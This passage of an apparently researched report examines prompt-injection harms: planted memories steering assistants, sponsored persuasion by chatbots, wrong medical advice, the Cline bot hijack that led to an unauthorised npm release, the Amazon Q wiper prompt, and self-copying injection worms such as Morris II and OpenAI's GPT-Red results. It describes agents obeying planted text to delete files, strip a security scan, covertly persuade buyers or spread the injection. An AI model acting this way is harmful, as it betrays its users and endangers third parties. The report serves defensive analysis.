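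Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. A planted instruction is easier to find there than in a hijack that lasts for one conversation, because it stays saved. But users have to suspect something first, and a note that some website is a reliable source doesn't look alarming.

### Whether a steered assistant changes what people choose

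*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides better evidence about the effect on buyers. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and each participant would receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

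| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

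Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Listing these books first in the chat did not significantly change the rate compared with the search page, but persuasion nearly tripled it. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce that rate. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive but harder to catch, so the 61.2% and 9.5% figures come from different groups of people and it would be wrong to quote them together.

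The accuracy figures include a zero for every participant who noticed no bias, which was most of them. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured.

Wang and colleagues tested suppliers who address instructions to an assistant, but the customers in their experiment were language models. Salvi and colleagues show that a chatbot can steer people too, but its instructions came from its operator and explicitly told it to persuade. A planted memory might not produce the same behaviour. If it only moves a company's name up a list, the result for neutral placement suggests that the effect could be small. The prompts that carried full marketing copy are closer to the persuasion condition because they give the assistant arguments to use.

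The stakes were also low. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book, more than 60% in every group took the dollar. The persuaded participants were no more willing to give up their books than the others, which suggests that they did not feel pushed into a bad choice. After learning which books the chatbot had promoted, about 5% of participants in the persuasion groups switched from the book to the money. An assistant can clearly influence a choice this minor, but it is less certain that it could influence the choice of a pension or a cloud contract.

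### Whether people recognise wrong medical advice

People have more reason to be careful about medicine than about e-books, but studies disagree on how careful they are. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, found little sign of caution. In three experiments, 300 people without medical expertise read answers to questions that patients had posted on an online health service. Doctors had written some of the answers, and GPT-3, by then an old model, had written the rest. A panel of four physicians had sorted GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy.

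Participants who tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were right about half the time. In the second experiment, 96 participants rated answers without knowing the source. They judged 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers valid, compared with 81% of the doctors' answers. When asked to imagine themselves as the patient, they rated their tendency to follow the advice at 3.85 out of 5 for the low-accuracy AI answers and 3.68 for the doctors' answers.

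Neither of these differences was statistically significant, so Digital Health Insights (2025) overstates the result when it reports that people preferred AI advice to doctors' advice even when the AI was wrong. Shekar and colleagues did show that participants failed to rate the weaker answers lower. However, an answer could enter the low-accuracy group when most of the physicians had rated it "maybe", so some of these answers may have been vague or incomplete without being dangerous.

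In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) got a more reassuring result. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, five of which contained wrong advice. Between 11% and 36% of participants judged each piece of wrong advice accurate, compared with 62% to 87% for the correct advice. Participants also trusted the wrong advice less, by about two points on a seven-point scale. Their average willingness to follow it ranged from 2.4 to 3.8, below the midpoint, compared with 4.3 to 5.9 for correct advice.

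The gap between the two studies is probably due in part to the kinds of mistakes they tested. One of Denecke and Gabarron's wrong answers told the user that heartburn is never dangerous and that she should ignore it, and only 11% of participants believed it. The most widely believed wrong answer was less blunt, attributing a headache with disturbed vision to probable eye strain or dehydration. Denecke and Gabarron classified the answers themselves, without a clinician's check. They also showed the answers to everyone in the same order, so participants may have become more suspicious as they went along.

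Participants in this study also knew that they were judging a chatbot. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, tested the effect of that knowledge by giving 2,280 people identical advice under different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed an AI had been involved. This casts doubt on the assumption in the reports on Grok and Gemini that an assistant's name makes a message more credible. In medicine, the name seems to make the message less credible, although fluent wording may offset this.

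Neither Shekar and colleagues nor Denecke and Gabarron showed people advice that an attacker had altered. The wrong answers in their studies were ordinary mistakes or deliberate examples of bad advice. In the JAMA Network Open experiment, by contrast, the planted text gave the model a fake meta-analysis to cite. An answer that appears to be based on research could well persuade more people than one telling them to ignore their heartburn.

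### What people do with a chatbot's suggestions

All of these medical studies ask people to rate a finished answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) instead let people hold their own conversations with a model. The study gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of a patient's symptoms and asked them to decide what care was needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions that might be responsible. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

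When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. Some of the gap arose because users didn't mention important symptoms. But the chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations or more, and many users then left it out of their answer.

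The users often disregarded good suggestions, so it is hard to assume that people do whatever a chatbot tells them. But they were not much better at discarding bad suggestions. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those users finally listed. Choosing at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have been almost as accurate. If an attacker had added a false suggestion, many users would probably have had no reliable way to reject it, though some would have overlooked it along with the rest.

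Bean and colleagues also repeated the study with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a reason for caution about the JAMA Network Open experiment, where the patient followed a fixed six-turn pattern. A real patient might describe her symptoms badly, ask a better question about safety, or leave the chat and call a relative.

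The models in Bean and colleagues' study are old, an objection OpenAI raises in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). A spokesperson said that current models answer health questions significantly better than the one tested and cited internal data on common errors. Better models should make fewer mistakes of their own, but that does not show how they behave when someone feeds them forged evidence. Their better writing could also make altered advice more convincing.

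### When the doctor relies on the assistant

Altered advice could also reach a patient through her doctor, and she may never know an assistant was involved. Several experiments show that doctors often accept bad recommendations, even though they have the training to notice them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into some of ChatGPT's suggestions. Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though they were free to ignore them. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy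 and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect among 111 medical students, whose diagnoses got worse with misleading explanations but did not significantly improve with correct ones.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to read and told them that a new AI product was suggesting how to classify each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

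The study used no real AI product, and the suggestions were classifications rather than conversation. But the sequence resembles a hijack more closely than most studies of medical chatbots do. A hijacked assistant has usually been useful for months before it gives the altered answer, so its user has good reason to trust it.

### From bad advice to an injured patient

Lee and colleagues call the weaknesses they found "an imminent threat" and say that using these models to advise patients remains premature. They have strong evidence that planted text can change a model's answer, but much weaker evidence that patients will come to harm, because no patients took part. For patients to be harmed, the attack would also have to happen outside the laboratory. Microsoft found real companies planting instructions for promotion, some of them on health sites, but reported no case of altered treatment.

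The effect of altered answers on patients' decisions is the least tested step. None of these experiments showed people medical advice that planted text had changed and then recorded what they did. As an illustration, if people believed such advice as often as they believed the wrong answers in Denecke and Gabarron's study, a 94.4% success rate against the model would mean that between 11% and 34% of patients judged the bad advice accurate, and fewer might act on it. The real figure could be higher if the forged evidence is convincing, or lower if patients check the advice. Asking people what they would do in an imagined illness can't establish that figure.

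A patient who believes the advice may still be unable to follow it. Thalidomide, methotrexate, oxycodone and meperidine are prescription drugs, so a doctor and a pharmacist would normally have to go along with the mistake. Red ginseng needs no prescription. Its results were the least alarming in the JAMA Network Open experiment, but the hidden instructions to recommend it succeeded in every attempt, and the recommendation usually persisted after the question about safety. A person with blood in her stools who tries ginseng for two months could be seriously harmed by the delay.

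Advice that keeps someone away from a doctor is therefore a more plausible cause of injury than advice to take a notorious drug. In a survey of more than 5,500 American adults in late 2025, Gallup found that 25% had used AI for health information. It estimates that about 14 million adults have skipped a visit to a health provider after doing so. Some of those visits were surely unnecessary, and the figure does not show that anyone received bad advice or became ill. Only 4% of those who used AI for health information strongly trusted its accuracy, so people evidently act on advice they have doubts about.

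A second opinion would stop many of these mistakes, but not everyone gets one. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* reports that 32% of American adults were turning to AI for health information in early 2026. In Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, researchers at the health policy organisation KFF say that few people who get health information from AI or social media check it with a doctor or another source. Some may have no doctor to ask. Among those who used AI for health information, KFF found that 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider. These patients would have the fewest chances to discover that an assistant's advice was wrong.

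## The Cline software release of February 2026

On February 17, 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular AI coding assistant. Developers who installed it also received OpenClaw, a second AI agent they had not asked for. The attacker probably gained the ability to publish it by hijacking a different assistant, a bot that sorted bug reports for Cline's maintainers. Installing a program can be enough to run an attacker's code, so people have less chance to stop a mistake in software than in medicine, where a patient can ignore an assistant's bad advice and a pharmacist can refuse to dispense the drug.

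### How a bug report could lead to a release

Programmers rely on packages, ready-made software that they download from a public store called a package registry. GitHub runs npm, the registry where Cline publishes the command-line version of its assistant. Cline distributes its code editor extensions through other marketplaces. To publish a new version, a package's makers send the registry a publishing credential, often a long string of characters called a token. The registry checks the token but not who sent it, so anyone with a copy can publish under the makers' name.

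Open-source projects such as Cline let the public report faults by opening an "issue" on the project's GitHub page. An issue-sorting bot saves maintainers time by reading each new issue and writing a first reply. Cline added one, running on Anthropic's Claude, on December 21, 2025.

In *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Snyk, a security company and Cline partner, traced the danger to two settings the maintainers chose. One let anyone with a GitHub account start the bot by opening an issue, and the other let the bot run any command on its host machine. The maintainers had also set up the bot so that a stranger's words went straight into its instructions.

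The bot had no publishing credentials, but Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an outsider could use it to reach the process that had them. He tested the first step, hijacking the bot, on a copy of the project. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that Claude obeyed the planted instruction in every attempt, but does not give the number of attempts.

### Eight weeks from the bot to the release

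Most of the dates below come from Khan and from Cline's advisory, listed in the public OSV database as *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). The January 28 event comes from Michael Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), an investigation he carried out with the help of an AI agent. Times are Pacific.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
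| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the bot |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan privately reports the weakness to Cline |
| January 28 | An unknown account opens an issue with planted instructions on Cline's real project |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's release process fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| February 9 | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the bot about 30 minutes later |
| February 10 | An anonymous person tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials |
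| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| February 17, 3:26 a.m. | The unauthorised version appears on npm |
| February 17, 3:40 a.m. | The security company StepSecurity flags it as suspicious |
| February 17, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version |
| February 17, 11:30 a.m. | Cline marks the unauthorised version as one to avoid |

Cline's assurance of February 11 was wrong. In a letter that Khan reproduces, the company later admitted that it had deleted the wrong npm token on February 9 and left the exposed one working. The anonymous message had given it a second chance to catch the mistake. Cline responded by checking its past releases, including 41 versions on npm, and correctly found nothing unauthorised. But an audit of past releases can't show whether a stolen token still works, so Cline also needed to check the token itself.

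### What is known about the attacker's route

Someone published the February 17 version with a valid Cline token, which Cline accepts had been exposed. Cline also confirmed that the bot's design needed fixing. Someone did try to hijack the real bot. Bargury recovered the deleted issue of January 28 from a public archive of GitHub activity and found that its author had copied Khan's test material. Khan confirmed to him that the test copy of the project had been public.

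Other parts of the story are inferences, including that this attempt succeeded, that it gave the attacker the npm token, and that the same person used the token 20 days later. Bargury has "high confidence" in this explanation, but he could not recover the unknown account's scripts, which had disappeared. Khan was more cautious at first. The failures in Cline's release process resembled the traces of a tool he had released, and he called the bot the most obvious way in, but he wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had used the bot. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes a later update to his article, in which he wrote more firmly that someone else had found his test material and used it to attack Cline and obtain its credentials.

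SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) correctly notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. The Hacker News (2026) nonetheless described Khan's route as "exactly what happened" in an article that also called the attacker's identity unclear. The evidence still strongly supports that route. Somebody attacked the bot, signs of tampering appeared in the release process three days later, and a stranger then claimed to have working credentials while one exposed credential did still work. The attacker could have stolen the token some other way, but that would require a considerable coincidence. Records showing that the bot followed the planted text and that the token then left Cline's systems would confirm the route.

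Snyk's account that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure cannot be right, because the bot no longer existed by then. The attacker needed only the token at that point. If the token came through the bot, it was almost certainly stolen before Khan published anything.

The attacker's motive is less clear. Bargury believes the attacker was a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in return for rewards, because the same account had just tested a different kind of attack on a project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. The harmless payload fits that explanation. But a bug hunter who only wanted to prove the flaw was real could have shown Cline the token without publishing anything to its users.

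If the inference is right, the bot never sent anything to the developers who received OpenClaw, so being careful with AI output would not have protected them. They relied on Cline's name, and most had no reason to know that the bot existed. In the Grok campaign, the chatbot itself published the malicious link, whereas here the attacker published the release using a credential obtained through the hijacked assistant.

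### How much harm the release did

Likhith (2026) put the number of downloads at about 4,000 in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, an article for StepSecurity. Others counted these downloads as victims. For example, the Linux news site LWN passed on the headline *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), and Krebs on Security (2026) wrote of "thousands of systems" with OpenClaw installed.

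Download counts don't show how many machines installed a package, because automated build systems may fetch the same package many times a day and security scanners download packages without installing them. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads of Cline's package for the 30 days up to the attack, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The 4,000 downloads were therefore close to the package's ordinary traffic, so the number of people exposed was roughly the number who normally download it in eight hours. Some certainly did install the package, since Microsoft's security team noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

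OpenClaw is a legitimate but powerful program that users allow to run commands and read files on their computers. Likhith warned that it sets up a persistent background service, which would give an attacker a lasting foothold. Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the attacker's Cline release neither installed nor started this service. Likhith also mentioned a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but the attacker's release fetched the latest version. A reader on LWN pointed out that OpenClaw does nothing useful until someone connects it to a language model. Most of those affected probably ended up with an unwanted, idle program on their computers.

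Experts disagreed about whether affected developers should replace their passwords and keys. Plate saw no need, while Snyk advised replacing any that were on the machine. Plate's view fits the evidence better, because the only change to the package was that it also installed OpenClaw. Following Snyk's advice takes a few hours and protects developers if the analysts missed something.

The official severity rating was "low". Bargury objected that the severity was "as high as it gets", and a separate OSV database entry, *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), lists the same release as malware. The low rating describes what the added software did, whereas Bargury was judging the access that the attacker had. Plate thought the episode was more like a prank than a serious attack, which is a fair description of the result.

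The same access could have done far more damage. SafeDep notes that the installation step used to fetch OpenClaw could have delivered a program that steals credentials. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that attackers did this in September 2026 with packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents. They reportedly took the company's publishing tokens and used its packages to collect developers' cloud keys and other secrets. Nobody appears to have hijacked an AI system to get in, but as in the Cline case, the attack reached developers through a company's own packages.

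A thief with a developer's keys may be able to reach an employer's systems and its customers' records. If the keys include a publishing token for another package, the thief can repeat the attack through that package, much as injected instructions can copy themselves from one assistant to the next. Khan was most worried about Cline's editor extension, because Cline claimed 5 million installations and many editors update extensions automatically. The anonymous sender of the February 10 message claimed to have a working credential for one of the marketplaces that carry the extension. Cline found no unauthorised release there, so if the claim was true, the sender either chose not to use the credential or lost the chance when Cline replaced it.

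### What each party could have done

Cline's maintainers had the most opportunities to prevent the attack. Khan and Snyk both recommended limiting the bot to reading issues and writing replies, which is all it needed to sort them. A stranger could still have tricked such a bot into writing something foolish, but it could not have run the attacker's commands. Khan also advised using separate credentials for Cline's nightly test versions, because the existing credentials could also publish finished versions.

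The maintainers had already adopted a safer method called "trusted publishing", in which the registry accepts a package directly from the project's automated build system. The system uses a short-lived credential and records which source code went into the package. According to Likhith, every earlier legitimate release had been published this way. But Plate concluded from the package's records that Cline had not turned off publishing by ordinary token. The attacker used this older method. Cline's advisory lists the move to trusted publishing as a fix made after the attack, but since Cline was already using it, the change that mattered was probably the removal of token publishing.

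Anthropic supplied both the model and the software that connected it to GitHub. A model that resisted planted instructions better might have stopped this attempt, but in David C's view nobody can count on a model to resist all of them. A supplier can help more reliably through the connecting software, which could refuse to run, or at least display a prominent warning, when an owner opens a bot to the public and also lets it run any command. Public access already appears to have been off by default, so Cline's maintainers would have had to turn it on deliberately. Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly on the incident. Whether a supplier in its position owes anything to the people affected is a question for product liability law.

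The npm registry had evidence that something was wrong as soon as the package arrived. An ordinary account, rather than the usual build system, had published it, the record of its source was missing, and it contained a new instruction to install other software. StepSecurity's monitoring detected the change within 14 minutes using public information. npm could have held the release until a maintainer confirmed it. Superagent (2026), another security company, argued that registries should examine how every package behaves at publication. Such checks would delay some honest releases, since projects sometimes change how they publish, but a confirmation request seems a small burden for a package with hundreds of thousands of monthly downloads.

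Two months earlier, GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced that npm had ended an older type of token and made two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, the default for new packages. Existing packages kept their settings, and Cline's token still worked in February. Exempting existing packages avoids breaking established projects, but these projects have the most users to protect.

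Developers could have protected themselves by waiting to install the new version. StepSecurity sells a check that blocks any package version less than two days old, and Likhith reasons that researchers detect most such attacks within the first 24 hours. In this case, a delay of even one working day would have been enough. Monitoring software found the problem, so detection would not have been slower if every developer had waited. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes exceptions for them.

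Checking each package for a record of its source would also have worked for developers who chose Cline directly. Plate doubts that people can do this by hand for everything they install, because one package may bring in hundreds or thousands of others. He wants npm and similar tools to let developers block any version that lacks a source record when earlier versions had one. StepSecurity, Endor Labs, SafeDep, Snyk and Superagent sell software security products, so they have an interest in recommending more checks. However, trusted publishing and a short delay don't require buying anything from them.

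### The dispute over how the disclosure was handled

Khan tried to reach Cline for more than five weeks. He used GitHub's private reporting system and emailed the company's security address on January 1, wrote to a Cline developer on January 8, messaged the chief executive on X on January 18, and tried email again on February 7. The only answer was what looked like an automatic reply with a ticket number. He then published the details while the bot was still running, and Cline removed the bot within about half an hour.

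Cline called its own response time "unacceptable" and promised to answer future reports promptly. But Likhith thanked the maintainers for acting swiftly against the bad release, and Superagent called both the 30-minute repair and the eight-hour replacement fast. The 30 minutes are counted from public disclosure and the eight hours from the bad release, so neither includes the 39 days between Khan's first report and his publication. If Cline had removed the bot in the first 27 of those days, the known attack of January 28 would have had no bot to hijack.

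Publishing a working method before the owner has fixed the flaw always carries a risk, but Bargury rejected the initial impression that Khan's article had caused the attack, because the attempt on the real bot came a week and a half before the article. Khan's public test copy is harder to excuse. It contained planted instructions that anyone could read, and if Bargury is right, the attacker found them there. Khan said in an update, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026), that he did no overt testing on Cline's own project. That was considerate, but a private copy would have protected Cline's users better.

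Khan's article may have helped some Cline users. He advised people not to update Cline from npm until the company had dealt with the risk, and anyone still following that advice on February 17 avoided the bad release. Cline had meanwhile told Khan that its users did not need to do anything.

### The Amazon Q extension of July 2025

Seven months before the Cline release, an attacker reached users of Amazon Q, a coding assistant made by Amazon's cloud division AWS. The attacker stole a credential by conventional means and then distributed instructions for the AI. The Cline attack was roughly the reverse, as the attacker probably used planted language to hijack a bot and then distributed ordinary software.

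The attacker told reporters that the attack began with a proposed change to the public code of Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the proposal to July 13. AWS (2025) found that the attacker had taken an access token from the system that automatically builds and tests such proposals. The token had wider permissions than it needed, as AWS acknowledged in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), so the attacker could alter the project directly. The alteration then automatically went into the official release of July 17.

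The added text told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first report of the incident, described the actual risk as low. The inserted code was supposed to start the assistant and give it the instructions whenever someone opened the extension. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government agency's list of software flaws, the code ran, but a syntax error kept it from reaching the assistant. AWS says that no customer's systems changed as a result. The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times over its whole history, but that figure does not show how many people received the altered version.

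If the code had worked, training the model to distrust web pages and incoming messages would probably have helped little, because the instructions would have come from the assistant's own software, which users had installed from Amazon. A rule that the assistant must ask before deleting anything would have been more useful, provided that the attacker could not switch it off in the same release.

The attacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater" and said that a more harmful version had been possible. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, wrote that the attacker had wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem, and judged that it had not. AWS published its bulletin on July 23, six days after the release. AWS withdrew the altered version, replaced the stolen credential and issued a clean update. It also advised other projects not to run automatic builds on proposals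 from people they don't trust, advice similar to what Cline's maintainers needed about their bot.

A month later, attackers combined tampered software with working instructions for AI assistants. Snyk describes how malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, started assistants already installed on developers' computers, including Claude Code and Amazon Q, and used them to look for credentials to steal. The assistants searched with whatever access the developers had given them.

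## Injected instructions that copy themselves into outgoing messages

A hijacked assistant can also reach people who never deal with it directly, if the recipients of its messages use AI assistants too. Suppose a customer of the small shop lets an assistant read her email. The shop's hijacked assistant sends her a delivery update containing both the link and the attacker's instruction. Her assistant reads the update, obeys the instruction and copies it into the next messages it writes to her colleagues and friends.

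The customer is a third party to the shop's assistant, but she also owns the next assistant to receive the injected instructions. Her colleagues may never have heard of the shop, and the instructions reach them from someone they know. She has one advantage over most victims of a hijacked assistant, because she decides what her own assistant may do after it reads a stranger's email.

Security researchers use the word "worm" for a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and also for these injections. An injection, however, is ordinary text, and it spreads only if a language model reads and follows it at every step. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* instead describes malware that uses AI models to attack devices.

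### Morris II

In a 2023 test by Greshake and colleagues, a mock email assistant forwarded an injected prompt to everyone in an address book. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) studied what could happen if the recipients had assistants too. They named their attack Morris II, after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

The assistants used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant material and gives it to the model along with the request. The database held the user's emails, and new ones were added automatically. A planted instruction could stay there until the assistant looked up old emails to help it write a new one. If the model obeyed the instruction, it copied it into the new email, along with private information from the user's other messages. The recipient's assistant stored that email in its own database,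 where the process could begin again. The attacker only had to send the first email and did not need to know which model the assistants used.

The database lets the copied instructions reach people other than the attacker. An assistant that answers the attacker's email sends the text back to the attacker, who already has it. In *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, Schneier quotes Ben Nassi's explanation that the infection spreads to new hosts when the assistant uses the stolen material to answer someone else.

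Cohen and colleagues tested the attack with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. The worm compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails the model wrote. The researchers varied the planted text, the model, the method of searching the database, the number of old emails retrieved and the number of steps the text had travelled, up to 20. According to TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems*, the stolen information included social security and credit card numbers.

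Cohen and colleagues attacked only an application they had written themselves, to avoid releasing a worm. They thought Microsoft's and Google's email assistants had the features the worm needed, but did not test it on them. The one-in-five rate therefore applies to their own application, running on models that are now long out of date. At the time, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the researchers had relied on "user input that hasn't been checked or filtered", which suggests the company saw this largely as a problem for application developers. Two years later, OpenAI was training its own models against the same behaviour.

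Cohen and colleagues also proposed a detector, the Virtual Donkey. It compares a model's input with its output, because a self-copying instruction has to appear in both. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. It also worked on a second collection of emails and on worms whose wording and purpose were new to it.

Because nearly all email is harmless, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would make most alarms false. If one outgoing message in 10,000 carried a worm, the detector would raise about 150 false alarms for each real one. The rate could also be higher in an office where people often quote the messages they answer, since quoting puts the same text into the input and the output.

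### What OpenAI found in June 2026

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published a post called "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the finding to June 27, about three months earlier. It came from GPT-Red, an AI system that OpenAI built to attack its own models. OpenAI trained the system to discover new prompt injections, then used those attacks to make GPT-5.6 more resistant (Wallace, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

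CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the post on how the experiment worked. OpenAI gave the attacking model an ordinary goal, such as making the target carry out an unwanted task, and a second goal of making the target repeat the injection somewhere public. The targets were agents doing everyday work in training environments, often with access to email or a calendar. The experiment shows that an automated attacker can write self-copying text when its developers ask for it, but not that assistants begin copying instructions without an attacker.

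In the simplest example, a user asked an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book a session. Planted text told the agent to reply in Spanish, though the email was in English, and the agent did so and copied the planted text into its reply. Another agent was making a spreadsheet when a false system warning in the data led it to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. In a third example, an agent removed a security scan from the script that builds a program. This would most affect the program's users, who would have no reason to suspect that their software had missed a safety check.

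In the longest example, the agent read a series of apparently related messages in Slack, a workplace chat service, that led it away from the user's task, until it sent messages for the attacker and reposted the injection. Antipov (2026), in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*, reports that the injections also spread through code comments.

The agents in the email and file examples ran on internal research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The Slack agent ran on GPT-5.5. Both are older than GPT-5.6, the model that OpenAI was hardening when it made the discovery. Cross, Antipov and CBINEWS do not give an attack success rate, so the examples show that these models could copy an injection, but not how often they would.

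OpenAI simulated all the tools the agents used, so no real email left the test and no one lost any files. Cross also points out that the published examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of agents infecting each other. In the email example, the reply went back to the trainer's assistant, where the text had come from. To spread, the text would have needed an assistant at that end to read the reply, obey it and write to somebody new. The claim in Antipov's headline that prompt injection has learned to multiply is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports.

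Morris II passed through a succession of simulated assistants, though with much weaker models than today's. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which is closer to current practice, reports laboratory experiments in which a worm moved between different agent products with no human action at any step. Such an attack may therefore not need every victim to use the same assistant.

### When the spread grows and when it dies out

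Whether an injection keeps spreading depends on how many new assistants each hijacked one goes on to hijack. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases and call it the reproduction number, *R*. For a self-copying message, it is the product of three other numbers:

*R* = *n* × *a* × *h*

Here *n* is the number of new people each hijacked assistant sends the text to, *a* is the share of those people whose assistant reads the message, and *h* is the share of those assistants that obey the text and pass it on. If *R* is above 1, each round of hijackings is larger than the one before, and if it is below 1, the rounds shrink until the spread dies out. The figures in this table are invented.

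| | Spread grows | Spread dies out |
|---|---|---|
| New recipients per hijacked assistant (*n*) | 20 | 20 |
| Share with an assistant that reads the message (*a*) | 30% | 30% |
| Share of those assistants hijacked and passing it on (*h*) | 25% | 5% |
| New hijacked assistants for each existing one (*R*) | 1.5 | 0.3 |

If 100 assistants are hijacked at the start, the first set of figures gives about 5,800 new hijackings in the tenth round alone. The second set gives 30 in the first round, 9 in the next and about 43 new hijackings in total. With these values of *n* and *a*, the number of new hijackings grows from round to round if the text works on more than one assistant in six.

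An injected instruction that eventually stops spreading can still do a lot of harm. In the second example, 143 assistants each write to 20 people, reaching about 2,860 recipients. Most of these recipients have no assistant reading their mail, so they cannot pass the instruction on, but they can click a malicious link that arrives with it.

In Morris II's simulated network, everyone had an assistant, so *a* was 100%, and one email in five compromised a new assistant. At that rate, each compromised assistant would have had to write to roughly five new people, or slightly more, for the worm to grow. If only 30% of people had assistants, it would have had to write to about 17. A shop that sends delivery updates could reach that number much more easily than somebody who mostly emails the same few colleagues.

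The formula leaves out the fall in *n* as the text spreads. It counts only new recipients, and colleagues tend to write to each other, so more of the messages go to people who have already received the text. The formula also leaves out how long a round takes, which could be minutes if the assistants answer mail automatically, or days if each waits for its user to ask for something.

An attack that would die out within either of two groups of assistants can still grow if each group also infects the other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an example in which two such classes of agent together have a reproduction number of 1.092. In a simpler, invented case, each hijacked assistant hijacks on average 0.5 others of its own kind and 0.6 of the other kind. The total is 1.1, so the attack grows, although it would die out at 0.5 alone.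 A company that tests only the spread among its own assistants could therefore wrongly conclude that an attack would die out once they exchange mail with a supplier's assistants.

At 1.092, the number of new hijackings doubles about every eight rounds. Matsuoka then adds controls that isolate the agents from outside contacts and keep planted text from persisting in their storage, which lowers the figure from 1.092 to 0.381. His inputs are illustrative, like those in the table, so the comparison shows how such controls would work but does not measure any real system.

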